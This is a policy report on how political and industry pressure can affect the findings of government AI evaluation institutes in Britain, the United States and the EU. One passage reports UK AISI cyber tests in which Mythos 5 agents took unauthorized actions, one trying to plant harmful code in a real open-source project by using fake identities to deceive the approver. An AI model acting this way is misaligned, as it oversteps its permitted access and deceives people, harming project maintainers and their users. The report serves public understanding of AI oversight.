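# Analytic integrity standards for government AI evaluation institutes

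## What are government AI evaluation institutes, and where can pressure enter their work?

A government AI evaluation institute is a public body that tests advanced AI models to learn what they can do, what harm they could help someone cause, and how well their safeguards resist attempts to bypass them. The British institute came out of the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the American one dates from the same month. Governments wanted a source of knowledge about the most capable models other than the companies that build and sell them. An institute's finding is its conclusion about what the test scores mean. Others decide what policy to adopt in response.

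### Three institutes and a network

The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Since autumn 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump's preferred term for AI. No statute sets out its duties, though in June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to write the center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Its tasks come from the Commerce Secretary and the president's AI Action Plan, with seventeen from the plan according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. It cannot compel anyone. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation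 and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security.

The US center's recurring budget is $10 million to $11 million a year, and it had roughly $15 million to spend in 2026. Congress set aside "up to $10,000,000" for the center for the 2026 fiscal year, in wording that Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes, and NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* puts the existing base at $11 million. Press reports give different totals. The Associated Press story in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) gives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from Transformer, an online publication about AI, gives about $15 million and puts the British institute's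 budget at almost six times as much. Transformer's figure includes half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for technology projects, which MeriTalk reported when the fund made the award. The two ratios imply similar British budgets, roughly $80 million and $90 million, so the reports differ mainly over what to count on the American side.

For 2027 NIST requested $16 million more for the center, which would bring its budget to $27 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives $28 million for the same plan, probably because it counts an inflation adjustment of just under $1 million as part of the increase. The funding was not yet secured on 12 November 2026, when the Senate's spending bill was still a committee draft (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice*, 2026). Staff numbers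 are even less certain. NIST's budget lists 93 positions for AI work across the whole agency, and the 2027 request would add 34 for the center. Transformer reports only that the British institute has more than three times the center's staff.

That British body is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It is a directorate of a ministry, not a separate legal body, though in late 2026 it is unclear which ministry. Its website names the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), but Andy Burnham's new government has decided to disband that department and set up another for business, innovation, science and trade, as Computer Weekly reported. DSIT stated in its last annual report that the institute had more than 100 technical staff, had tested more than 30 advanced models, and had access agreements with the major developers. In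 October 2026 the government promised it a further £120 million ($161 million), according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Its powers are as limited as the American center's. The think tank CEPA points out that it can impose nothing on a company or on the government.

The EU AI Office is a different kind of body. It is part of the European Commission, which funds it and put its staff at more than 125 in 2025. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from makers of general-purpose models, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. A company cannot simply refuse to cooperate, but it also has far more to lose from an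 adverse finding.

In 2024, these three became founding members of an international network along with Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, Kenya and Australia. CEPA lists Germany, Brazil, Israel and China among the countries that have set up institutes since.

### Politicization, capture and three kinds of control

Analytic integrity means that a finding follows from the evidence and the method, not from what anyone wants it to be. An institute can lose it through politicization or capture. Politicization is the bending of a finding, or of the process behind it, towards what political leaders prefer, and it can happen quickly, through a single telephone call. Capture occurs when an evaluator comes to serve the interests of the companies it tests. It usually develops slowly, and it may happen without any instruction if staff want to keep their access to a company or expect to work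 there one day.

Government and industry pressure can also point the same way. A government that wants its own AI industry to win will tend to welcome mild findings about domestic models and harsh ones about foreign models, and so will the industry. CAISI's published tasks include serving as industry's "primary point of contact" in government and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. NIST justified the 2027 budget increase partly by citing the "global adoption of American AI." None of this shows that any finding is wrong, but staff at an institute with these tasks would know which results were welcome without being told.

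Ministers can give an institute some instructions without politicizing its work. An elected government is entitled to fund tests of whether AI models can help people make biological weapons before tests of whether they can sway people's political views, and the institute misleads nobody if it says openly what it tested and what it did not. The choice becomes a problem when it is hidden, or when it is made because of the results it will produce.

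A government may control an institute's staff, control what it publishes, or alter its findings. Control over staff means the power to hire, dismiss, fund and supervise the people who do the tests. Control over publication means the power to decide whether, when and how fully a finding appears. Alteration means changing the finding itself against the judgment of those who produced it. Evidence of one is not evidence of another. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, and that critics feared its findings "could be altered or muted." The reporting line concerns control over staff, and muting would concern control over publication. The story mentions alteration only as something critics feared, not as something that had happened. A safeguard against one of the three may not protect against the others. For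 example, a director whom no minister can dismiss may still lack the right to publish.

### One evaluation in seven steps

Testing a company's new model before release takes an institute seven steps: choosing the model, getting access, choosing the tests, elicitation, scoring, interpretation, and clearance for publication. Each step offers ways to interfere that are less obvious than falsifying a score, which would be the crudest method and a risky one, because the people who ran the test would know. Much of what follows draws on the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a candid account of its first year.

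Any rule for choosing which models to test leaves room for outside pressure. UK AISI began with systems likely to match or beat the best then available, judged roughly by the computing power used in training. It admitted that this could miss other dangerous systems. A minister can ask for more work on foreign models and less on domestic ones, and every resulting report may still be accurate. CAISI's task list mentions backdoors and covert malicious behavior only in connection with adversaries' systems. A company can also present a substantial upgrade as a minor update that needs no new test. UK AISI's list of changes that might call for retesting includes new tools, additional training for a particular field, and longer context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once).

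In Britain and the United States, companies give the institutes access voluntarily, so they also have a say in how long testing lasts, which determines how deep it can go. UK AISI described three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a written report. A standard round, with manual work and some probing by experts, takes another one to two weeks. The deepest tier takes several weeks and can include a full expert attack on the safeguards and trials with human volunteers. A worrying result in one tier triggers the next, so a company that offers ten days before launch has in practice ruled out the deepest tier without refusing any test. A minister who is courting the same company for investment can hint that the institute should not object to the ten days.

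When an institute chooses its tests, it decides which harms to look for. UK AISI's first-year list covered misuse, effects on society, autonomous action and the strength of safeguards. Governments can shorten such a list openly. When UK AISI changed its name, Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications. Narrower choices attract less notice. UK AISI found that a model's performance can vary greatly from one area of cyber security to another, so a low score in one area is weak evidence about the others. Someone who wanted a reassuring report could pick an area where the model scores low, and a company could similarly press for a familiar benchmark that doesn't reveal its model's weaknesses.

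**Elicitation** means the prompts, tools and computing effort an evaluator uses to bring out what a model can do. It matters because a model's first answer is a poor guide to its limits. Evaluators rewrite prompts, adjust settings, give the model extra training on similar tasks, bypass its safeguards, and build "scaffolding," which is software that lets it use the internet, manage files or try again after an error. UK AISI conceded that it was still far from being able to claim it could get as much out of a model as a determined user might. An evaluator can also overestimate a model's ability by practicing on the tasks used in the test, so the institute kept practice and test tasks separate.

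This is probably the easiest of the seven steps to distort. A failed test can mean that the model could not do the task or that the evaluators did not get it to, and readers cannot tell which if the report leaves out how hard the evaluators tried. A minister who wants a reassuring result can get one by keeping the team small or the deadline short. One who wants a foreign model to look weak can have the team spend three weeks tuning the domestic model and an afternoon on the foreign one. A company can withhold the version without safeguards or refuse the extra training.

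**Scoring** often requires judgment. Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark, but UK AISI also sets open-ended ones, which another AI model grades against a rubric written by experts. The institute calibrates these automatic graders against human scores, but somebody still has to decide which parts of an answer are essential and what earns partial credit. The result also depends on how many attempts are counted. A model that completes a task 10 percent of the time has about a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries. Both figures are correct, and which is the better measure depends on whether an attacker could keep trying. The company that made the model will have reasons to prefer the lower figure, as will a minister who has just announced a partnership with that company.

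**Interpretation** turns the score into a finding, usually by comparison. UK AISI compares models with human experts, non-experts or other leading models. The human baseline depends on whether the volunteers had internet access, how long they had and whether anyone rewarded them for effort. In a hypothetical case, a model scores 40 percent on a set of laboratory problems, while novices with a search engine score 30 and specialists score 60. One official could write that the model outperforms novices with a search engine, and another that it falls well short of an expert. The raw data support both statements, so ministers and companies can each lobby for the one they prefer. To address this, UK AISI intended to decide in advance which results would count as crossing a danger threshold, but it described this as a goal, not as its practice.

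**Clearance and publication** come last. Officials have good reason to review a draft before release, since a precise account of how a model helps with a pathogen could itself help someone misuse it. But the review also lets them delay a report until after the model's launch, cut it to a summary, or release some reports and withhold others. In June 2026, according to Transformer, the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, yet NIST's list of the center's output includes an entry on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released that August. Counting reports would not reveal a pattern like this, and NIST's own target for 2027 is a count: eight published evaluation reports with the extra funding and four without it, whichever models they cover. Companies can also influence what the public learns, because some of the information about UK AISI's tests comes from the "system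 cards" that developers write and publish with their own models.

### Why distance is no cure

An institute that had no contact with ministers or companies would be free of pressure from both, but it would have little to test and nobody to report to. Where access is voluntary, developers have to trust the evaluator with unreleased products. In a June 2026 debate that appears in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, the British government's spokesperson attributed UK AISI's early access to developers' respect for it. CEPA attributes some of the companies' trust to the institute's hiring of staff from Google DeepMind and other leading laboratories. Contact also makes models safer. CEPA reports that before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and that the company fixed all of them. The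 institute could not have done this if it had been hostile to OpenAI or had learned of the model only on launch day.

Institutes can't easily give up contact with government either. UK AISI notes that a detailed account of how a model could lead to harm often requires highly sensitive information about specific attackers and their methods, much of which is held by intelligence agencies. Findings also need to reach someone with the power to act on them. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI, and de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) went directly from the institute's two directors to the head of government. Transformer credits UK AISI with more influence across government than its American counterpart, CAISI, though an auditor might object to such close ties. According to Transformer,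 CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models only days before the Commerce Department imposed export controls on them. Its evaluations seem to have had little effect on the decision, which the president's advisers and several business leaders fought out among themselves. Some who favor CAISI's new line to the White House argue that it will give the center more influence, and they hope it will bring more money as well.

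## How independent of their governments have the institutes been?

Since early 2025 the US government has repeatedly used its control over the American institute's staff, and in June 2026 it told the institute to stop publishing its assessments. Press accounts describe findings that officials withheld or paid little attention to, but none that anyone changed. Britain's institute has no stronger formal protections, but published accounts describe less interference there.

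### The threatened cuts and the new name

The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, stepped down shortly after President Trump's second inauguration and later joined Anthropic, as Goldman recounts in *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (2026). In February 2025 Axios reported that the administration was including the institute in its mass firings of probationary employees, who are recent hires and easy to dismiss. Most of the institute's staff were probationary because the institute was little more than a year old.

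The motive for the threatened firings at the institute is unclear, because the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, was targeting probationary employees in every agency. Axios left open whether the team had singled out the institute for its subject or only because its staff were the easiest to fire. The same round threatened more than half the staff of CHIPS for America, a program to bring semiconductor manufacturing to the United States, which had nothing to do with AI safety. However, Vice President Vance had told a summit in Paris the week before that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety," and the institute's employees had not been invited to that summit.

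Critics at this stage worried more about capacity than about bias. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, told Fortune (2025) that the cuts would save a trivial sum and deprive the country of its "eyes and ears" for nuclear and biological risks from AI. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, warned of the loss of talented technical staff. Jim Secreto, a former Commerce Department official, told Axios that even if Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted a different policy, they would do best to keep the nonpartisan technical staff who could carry it out. I think this narrower point is more useful here. The institute did keep much of its expertise. Transformer reported in 2026 that people in Washington still rated its technical talent among the best in the city, and that Paul Christiano, who once led model alignment at OpenAI, was still its head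 of AI safety.

The policy changed in June 2025, when Lutnick re-established the institute as CAISI. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said, in a statement that Mitchell quotes in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). He complained that others had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and told the new center to evaluate and enhance American innovation. An evaluator told to enhance the products it evaluates has a conflicting mission, but Lutnick announced the orders publicly, so readers of CAISI reports could take them into account.

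A month later, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, described a still smaller role for government testing. He wanted NIST to produce standards, after which companies "can do all the evals that they ever imagined," FedScoop reported. But in January 2026 he told a House hearing that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources" and that the government found it hard to hire testing experts whom companies could pay far more, according to FedScoop. His views matter because the administration later chose him and another White House official to supervise the center's leaders.

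### The removal of Collin Burns

Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, started as CAISI's director on Monday, 20 April 2026, and was out by Thursday. A Commerce Department official told Mitchell that the department was grateful for his willingness to serve but had decided to go in another direction, and her sources said the decision came during his onboarding. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) quotes Washington Post sources who said the White House made the decision. They said that officials there were concerned about his time at Anthropic, and that some senior figures had not known of his selection beforehand. Both accounts could be true, since the department could have changed its mind on the White House's instructions.

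The objection to Burns seems to have been to Anthropic in particular, which was then in a bitter dispute with the administration over the Pentagon's use of its models. An administration worried about capture might reasonably have preferred a director who would not oversee tests of his former employer's models. But Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, pointed out that Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock to take the job, which removed the plainest financial conflict. Christiano, moreover, did not lose his post over his past at OpenAI. Ball concluded that the White House had "bumped" Burns because of his association with Anthropic, and called the decision an own goal.

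The reason the director lost his job matters more to the people who run the tests than the vacancy does. An evaluator who has seen a director lose his job over a link to one company may hesitate to write something favorable about that company's next model. Nobody has reported this happening, and it would be hard to detect.

The replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years as a vice president at MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, according to MeriTalk.

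### The deleted announcement and the halt to publication

On 5 May 2026 the center announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). It also disclosed that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Within days the announcement had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. Rozen found an error page at the address on 11 May, and later a redirect to CAISI's own site (*Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, 2026). Neither the department nor the White House answered her request for an explanation.

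The center took down a page announcing that Commerce had signed agreements with three more companies because of "sensitivity" at the White House, according to a Washington Post report cited in Uren's *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (2026). *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, by the Post's Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, describes a fight between Commerce officials and national security aides over who should test AI models. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, wanted a large evaluation center under the Director of National Intelligence, and the announcement would have been awkward for that plan. As far as anyone has reported, the agreements remain in place. The deletion did not change any test results.

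Anthropic's Mythos model had found more than 10,000 previously unknown software vulnerabilities, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. National security officials argued that intelligence agencies, not a civilian standards body, should examine a system with such abilities before its release. Uren thinks the agencies obviously belong in the work because of their knowledge of cyber security. He would not put them in charge of it, though, because companies also worry about chemical and biological weapons, where the National Security Agency (NSA) has no special expertise, and because AI affects the whole economy.

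Trump's executive order of 2 June partly favored the national security side. It directed the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of advanced models. It also let the NSA's director decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including Cairncross, had directed CAISI to pause its public reports while the government implemented the order. According to the summary of the Journal's account in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the center would continue testing models and working with other agencies.

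The Journal linked the directive to growing concern that people could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston neither confirmed nor denied the directive, and spoke of "a whole-of-government effort." The risk of misuse is a poor reason to stop every public report, since a report can omit details that would help an attacker.

One objection came from the president's own party. In a letter of 26 June to Cairncross and Kratsios, Senator Ted Budd welcomed the NSA's involvement but asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026). He wrote that CAISI's reports had compared leading Chinese models with American ones and had exposed security weaknesses in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, so that American businesses could avoid them. If he was right, the halt also stopped reports that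 the administration had good reason to like. That counts against the simplest suspicion, that officials acted to hide bad news about American companies, although a general halt would hide that news too.

### Fall's departure and the White House supervisors

Fall resigned on 20 July after about three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary (*Scoop*, 2026). The department's April statement had called him the "next Director" and had not mentioned a short term, but no account suggests that anyone forced him out. Of the events in the American record, his departure is the weakest evidence of interference. It left the center with a part-time acting director, Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director only three weeks earlier. The department promised a permanent successor within weeks, but there was still none in November.

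In October the administration planned to tighten its control of the center's leadership by moving three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) attributes this to a report by The Information, a technology news site. A senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited the two men to co-manage the center six months earlier, which would be about April, the month of Burns's removal. If they accepted promptly, Cairncross was already helping to run the center, with Lutnick's approval, when he helped to silence it in June.

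On 8 November, the Associated Press described a less formal arrangement. Two former officials told its reporter that people at CAISSI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The officials requested anonymity to protect current staff from repercussions. Perhaps the three transfers had become something less formal, or the two news organizations were describing different parts of one plan. The informality is itself a problem. An auditor or a congressional committee can find out who supervises whom after a formal transfer, but a spoken request to keep the White House informed may leave no record of who asked for what.

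The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about CAISSI. It pointed instead to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and to a report on AI risks that he had commissioned from his science advisers. The AP story, carried by ABC News, appears to be the most recent detailed account of the center's position.

### What officials and critics say about the move

A White House official defended the October plan by citing coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The problems were real. In June a changing group of officials was making the administration's decisions about Anthropic's models, and Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* describes a deepening clash between Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent over who should lead the response. A president who has to decide within days whether a model is too dangerous to release needs the test results quickly,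 from people who can answer questions about them. Moving the center's leaders closer to those decisions could help provide that.

Much of the disorder, though, came from higher up in the government. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials believed the June executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The center also worked with the security agencies through a taskforce with members from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. The taskforce had grown since the center was renamed, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Officials can exchange results through such a taskforce without giving the White House any authority over the people who produce them.

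The other argument for the move is that it could bring the center prominence and more money. This is at least plausible, because Kratsios, one of the new supervisors, had already said publicly in January that the center needed more money. No report yet shows that the center has received it.

In May, before the halt to publication, Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the nonprofit Humane Intelligence and was a US science envoy for AI, argued against White House control. She told Goldman that evaluations were a policy instrument and not really data-driven, and feared that they would become "another political tool that the administration wants to own and wield." Her claim goes further than those of the other critics. If evaluations are entirely political, no reporting line could make them neutral, and there would be little point in protecting the people who run them. But a score that another laboratory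 can reproduce from the same tests is not political, even if the choice of tests was.

Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the AP she hoped the government would leave such work to "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" acting for the public. Unnamed critics cited by the AP feared that the White House would soften findings in deference to the technology industry, which would be both politicization and industry capture.

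### Findings withheld, but none known to be altered

Most of these events concern staff. The table also separates claims that officials have confirmed from those based on anonymous accounts, because the two most serious claims, about the June halt and the informal reporting line, both come from anonymous sources.

| Event | Kind of control | What officials have confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Threatened dismissals, February 2025 | Staff | Nothing at the time |
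| New name and mission, June 2025 | None directly; an open change of instructions | All of it |
| Removal of Burns, April 2026 | Staff | The change of director, but not the White House's part in it |
| Deleted announcement, May 2026 | Publication, though not of a finding | Nothing, although anyone could see that the page had gone |
| Halt to public assessments, June 2026 | Publication | Nothing directly |
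| Fall's resignation, July 2026 | Staff, if anyone wanted him gone | The resignation, as the end of a temporary appointment |
| Plan to move three officials, October 2026 | Staff | Nothing on the record; an unnamed White House official defended it |
| Informal reporting line, November 2026 | Staff | Nothing |

The table doesn't include altered test results because no account of these events mentions any. I think this is somewhat reassuring, since people with inside knowledge talked to reporters in 2026 about Burns, the turf battle and the June directive, and a rewritten test result would have been a more damaging story than any of these. Officials also had little reason to rewrite a result if they could disregard it, and Transformer found that the center was only peripherally involved in the decisions on Anthropic's models and in the delay and later approval of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

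But the halt to publication also made alteration harder to discover. When the center published a full report, its evaluators could compare it with their draft, and outside researchers could compare the results with their own tests. A summary that passes only between officials gets neither check. The staff best placed to notice a change are also the people the AP's sources were trying to protect. So the lack of a known case of alteration is stronger evidence that none occurred before June 2026 than that none has occurred since.

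### The British institute

UK AISI is also part of a government department, and the British government also dropped the word "safety" from its name in 2025. It announced the change in February, just after the Paris summit at which Vance spoke and four months before Lutnick's announcement. Axios noted the timing but did not claim that Britain was following the American lead, and timing alone cannot establish that it was. The technology secretary presented the British change as a matter of security, while Lutnick presented his as freeing innovators from limits. Both ministers were openly redirecting an institute, which they were entitled to do, and neither change shows that a government interfered with an institute's findings.

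The British institute's leaders are, if anything, closer to the center of government than CAISSI's were before October. The British institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister. In September 2025 the institute gained an interim director who had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, according to Transformer. The institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to regulation by other bodies. Britain has brought intelligence experience into its civilian institute, whereas some American officials wanted to move the testing to the intelligence agencies.

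These ties lend some support to the Americans who think closeness brings influence. But the arrangements differ in who gives the orders, since Leung takes the institute's expertise to the prime minister, while the October plan would have two of the president's officials supervise the center's leaders. An adviser who depends on the prime minister's confidence still has a reason to avoid findings that would embarrass him, even if nobody tells her to.

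I know of no documented case in which a British minister stopped one of the institute's reports or had its conclusions changed. Transformer mentions none in its comparison of the two institutes, but it was arguing for a stronger CAISI and had little reason to look for faults in the British model. The absence of known cases is weak evidence of independence. The institute has no separate legal status to protect it, and a minister could probably delay a report through the department's ordinary authority over its staff. As far as is publicly known, the institute has not had to test a model while its government was in open conflict with the model's maker, as CAISI did with Anthropic.

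UK AISI's publishing record is easier to assess, because some of its findings appear in documents published by AI companies, which a British minister cannot easily block. Transformer points out that OpenAI's account of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's of Mythos and Fable list multiple vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. The difference may reflect how much each institute found, how much it shared, or what each company chose to include.

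## How can AI companies influence what a government evaluator finds?

A company that publishes an institute's findings in its own system card decides how much of them to include. In Britain and the United States, where access is voluntary, the company also affects what the institute can find by choosing which version of the model to share, which safeguards to switch off, how long the institute has to test it and how much help to give. It can also decline to share its next model with the institute.

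### What a company controls during a test

UK AISI wants both the version of each model that the company will release, which has been trained to refuse dangerous requests, and a "helpful only" version, which has not. Suppose the release version answers 5 of 100 questions about making a pathogen, and the helpful-only version answers 60. An institute that had only the release version would report a low score without knowing whether the model could not answer or refused to. The difference matters because users often find ways around refusals.

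The company's engineers usually know best how to get good results from their model. The AI Security Institute wants regular discussions with them and wants the company's internal test results to calibrate its own. If the company's testers scored 60 percent and the institute gets 40, the institute knows it has more work to do. If the company shares a low figure, or none, the institute may stop too early.

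To save time before a launch, UK AISI has considered doing most of its testing on a "proxy," an earlier model similar to the one the company will release. But the company knows better than the institute what changed between the two models, and UK AISI concedes that how to define "similar" is an open question.

Companies can also log the tests an institute runs on their servers. A company that did this would learn the questions and could train its next model on them, and the scores would then be a poor measure of the model's real ability. UK AISI therefore wants guarantees that companies will not log its work. It also writes and approves its methods and a draft of its report before it gets the model. This makes it harder for anyone to change the tests after seeing a result, but it cannot make a company share more.

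### The model that Britain did not get

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to UK AISI, though comparable American organizations did get access. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says the Financial Times described this as the first time a company had kept a major model from the institute before launch.

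A few weeks earlier, the institute had reported unauthorized behavior by the previous model, Mythos 5, during cyber tests. It recorded 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them involving Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. One agent tried to add harmful code to a real open-source project, using fake identities to persuade the person who had to approve it. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled the cyber safeguards. Investigators found no real-world harm.

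The timing suggests retaliation, but other explanations are plausible. Anthropic had paused some external cyber evaluations after the episode. British officials suspected a protectionist shift among American companies, and in June the US government had temporarily blocked foreign users from Anthropic's strongest models. OpenAI's agents had also taken unauthorized actions in the August tests, yet OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release. Anthropic had given no reason when ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* appeared, and a government spokesperson said the institute was still working with the company.

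Whatever the reason, the institute's leaders now know that after they publish a critical report, they might not receive the next model. That gives them a motive to soften the next report, even if Anthropic never intended it. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the decision a "worrying precedent." Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. The Next Web fairly cautions that withholding one model may be a single decision and not a policy.

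### What the access agreements disclose

A written agreement could protect an institute against some of this, but little is public about the ones that exist. In August 2024 the US institute signed separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes access to major new models before and after release, joint research on measuring and reducing risks, and feedback to the companies on possible safety improvements. The announcement does not specify whether a company may comment on a report before publication, what is confidential, or who owns the results. If a company owns the results, the institute may need the company's consent to publish them.

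By May 2026 CAISI had renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the president's AI Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* quotes a spokesperson describing the partnerships as "ongoing" under "updated MOUs" but does not identify any changed clauses. The Secretary had directed the center to enhance American innovation as well as evaluate it, so the new terms could be friendlier to the companies, or they could simply update the list of risks to test for.

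Britain has published several memoranda with AI companies, but they are broad statements of intent. The UK government's *Memorandum of understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* is voluntary, not legally binding, and "without prejudice to any binding agreements." Any rules on confidentiality or comment are probably in separate contracts. UK AISI reports back to developers before they release a model, which gives them time to fix weaknesses and to dispute the findings. Its account of its first year does not explain what happens if a company objects.

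These memoranda also combine testing with other things the government wants. The UK government's *Memorandum of understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* promises British scientists priority access to the company's research tools, and the next part promises closer work with UK AISI. In February 2025, the UK government used one press release to announce both the institute's new name and a partnership with Anthropic on public services and science. A minister reading a harsh draft report on one of these companies would have these benefits to lose, as well as access to the company's next model.

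UK AISI also does research with Google DeepMind, sharing data and publishing jointly, under an agreement the institute describes in *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*. The first subjects are AI's economic effects and ways to monitor a model's written reasoning, so Google does not co-author the results of tests on its own models. But an evaluator may find it awkward to criticize the company's model while writing a paper with its staff.

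### Staff, shares and company support

People move between the companies and the institutes. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI before joining the American institute, and Elizabeth Kelly joined Anthropic after leaving the institute. An evaluator may own shares in a former employer, feel loyal to old colleagues or hope for a job at one of the companies.

General ethics law covers part of the problem in the United States. Federal employees may not take part in a particular matter that would directly affect their finances, so they normally have to sell their shares in a company or stay out of its evaluation. Shares in a rival can create a conflict too, since a bad result for one company may help its rival. For a year after leaving a company, employees should stay out of matters in which it is a party if a reasonable person would question their impartiality, unless their agency authorizes them.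 The law limits how former officials can lobby the government on matters they handled, but it does not generally stop them from joining a company whose models they tested.

Because the field is so small, an institute that recused every former OpenAI employee from evaluating OpenAI's models would lose the help of the people who best understood those models. One compromise would be to let former employees advise on elicitation while others did the scoring and wrote the finding.

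UK AISI has claimed that outside evaluators gain legitimacy from having no conflicts of interest. Its account of its methods describes strict protection for companies' secrets, including code names for each company and each pre-release test, but no comparable rules on shareholdings or recusal. British civil servants do, however, have general duties to declare their interests.

The prospect of a job can matter to politicians as well. Rishi Sunak, who was prime minister when Britain founded its institute, later became a senior adviser to Anthropic. The committee that vetted the appointment did not think anyone could reasonably see it as a reward for his decisions in office. But the UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* also notes that his government's policies could look beneficial to a company like Anthropic, and it warns that his access to information poses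 risks and that the company could gain unfair access.

The EU has more specific rules for the outside experts it may appoint to test models. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires officials to consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI company, and any contracts the expert has had with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Each expert must declare interests. A company may object to an expert, but the Commission can dismiss the expert because of an objection only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the legal criteria. This makes it hard for a company to remove an expert simply because it expects a tough report. The article on independence sets no waiting period before an expert can take a job with the company.

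Companies also support some of the institutes' programs. UK AISI has built a coalition for research on AI alignment and safeguards that includes Amazon and Anthropic, according to a comment published by the law firm Pinsent Masons. Support for outside research is less worrying than help paying for the testers' salaries or computing would be, but the institute could still worry about losing it.

### The xAI agreement

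In early 2025 the American institute had an access agreement with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, while Musk was leading the federal cost-cutting drive that threatened the institute's staff. The two sides had negotiated and signed it under the Biden administration, according to sources in Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny*, so Musk did not use the threat of cuts to get it. The institute's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic had been announced, but the public learned of this one only in March, when Ben Buchanan, a former Biden adviser, mentioned it on a podcast.

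By then, Fortune had reported plans to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. xAI had just released its Grok 3 model. Axios could not determine whether the institute had tested it, and neither xAI nor NIST responded to questions.

Suppose the institute did test Grok 3 and found a serious weakness. The evaluators, most of them still on probation, would have had to report it to a company whose owner was running the drive to cut their jobs. They might have softened or delayed the report, or been harsher than the evidence justified to show that they were not afraid. There is no evidence that any of this happened.

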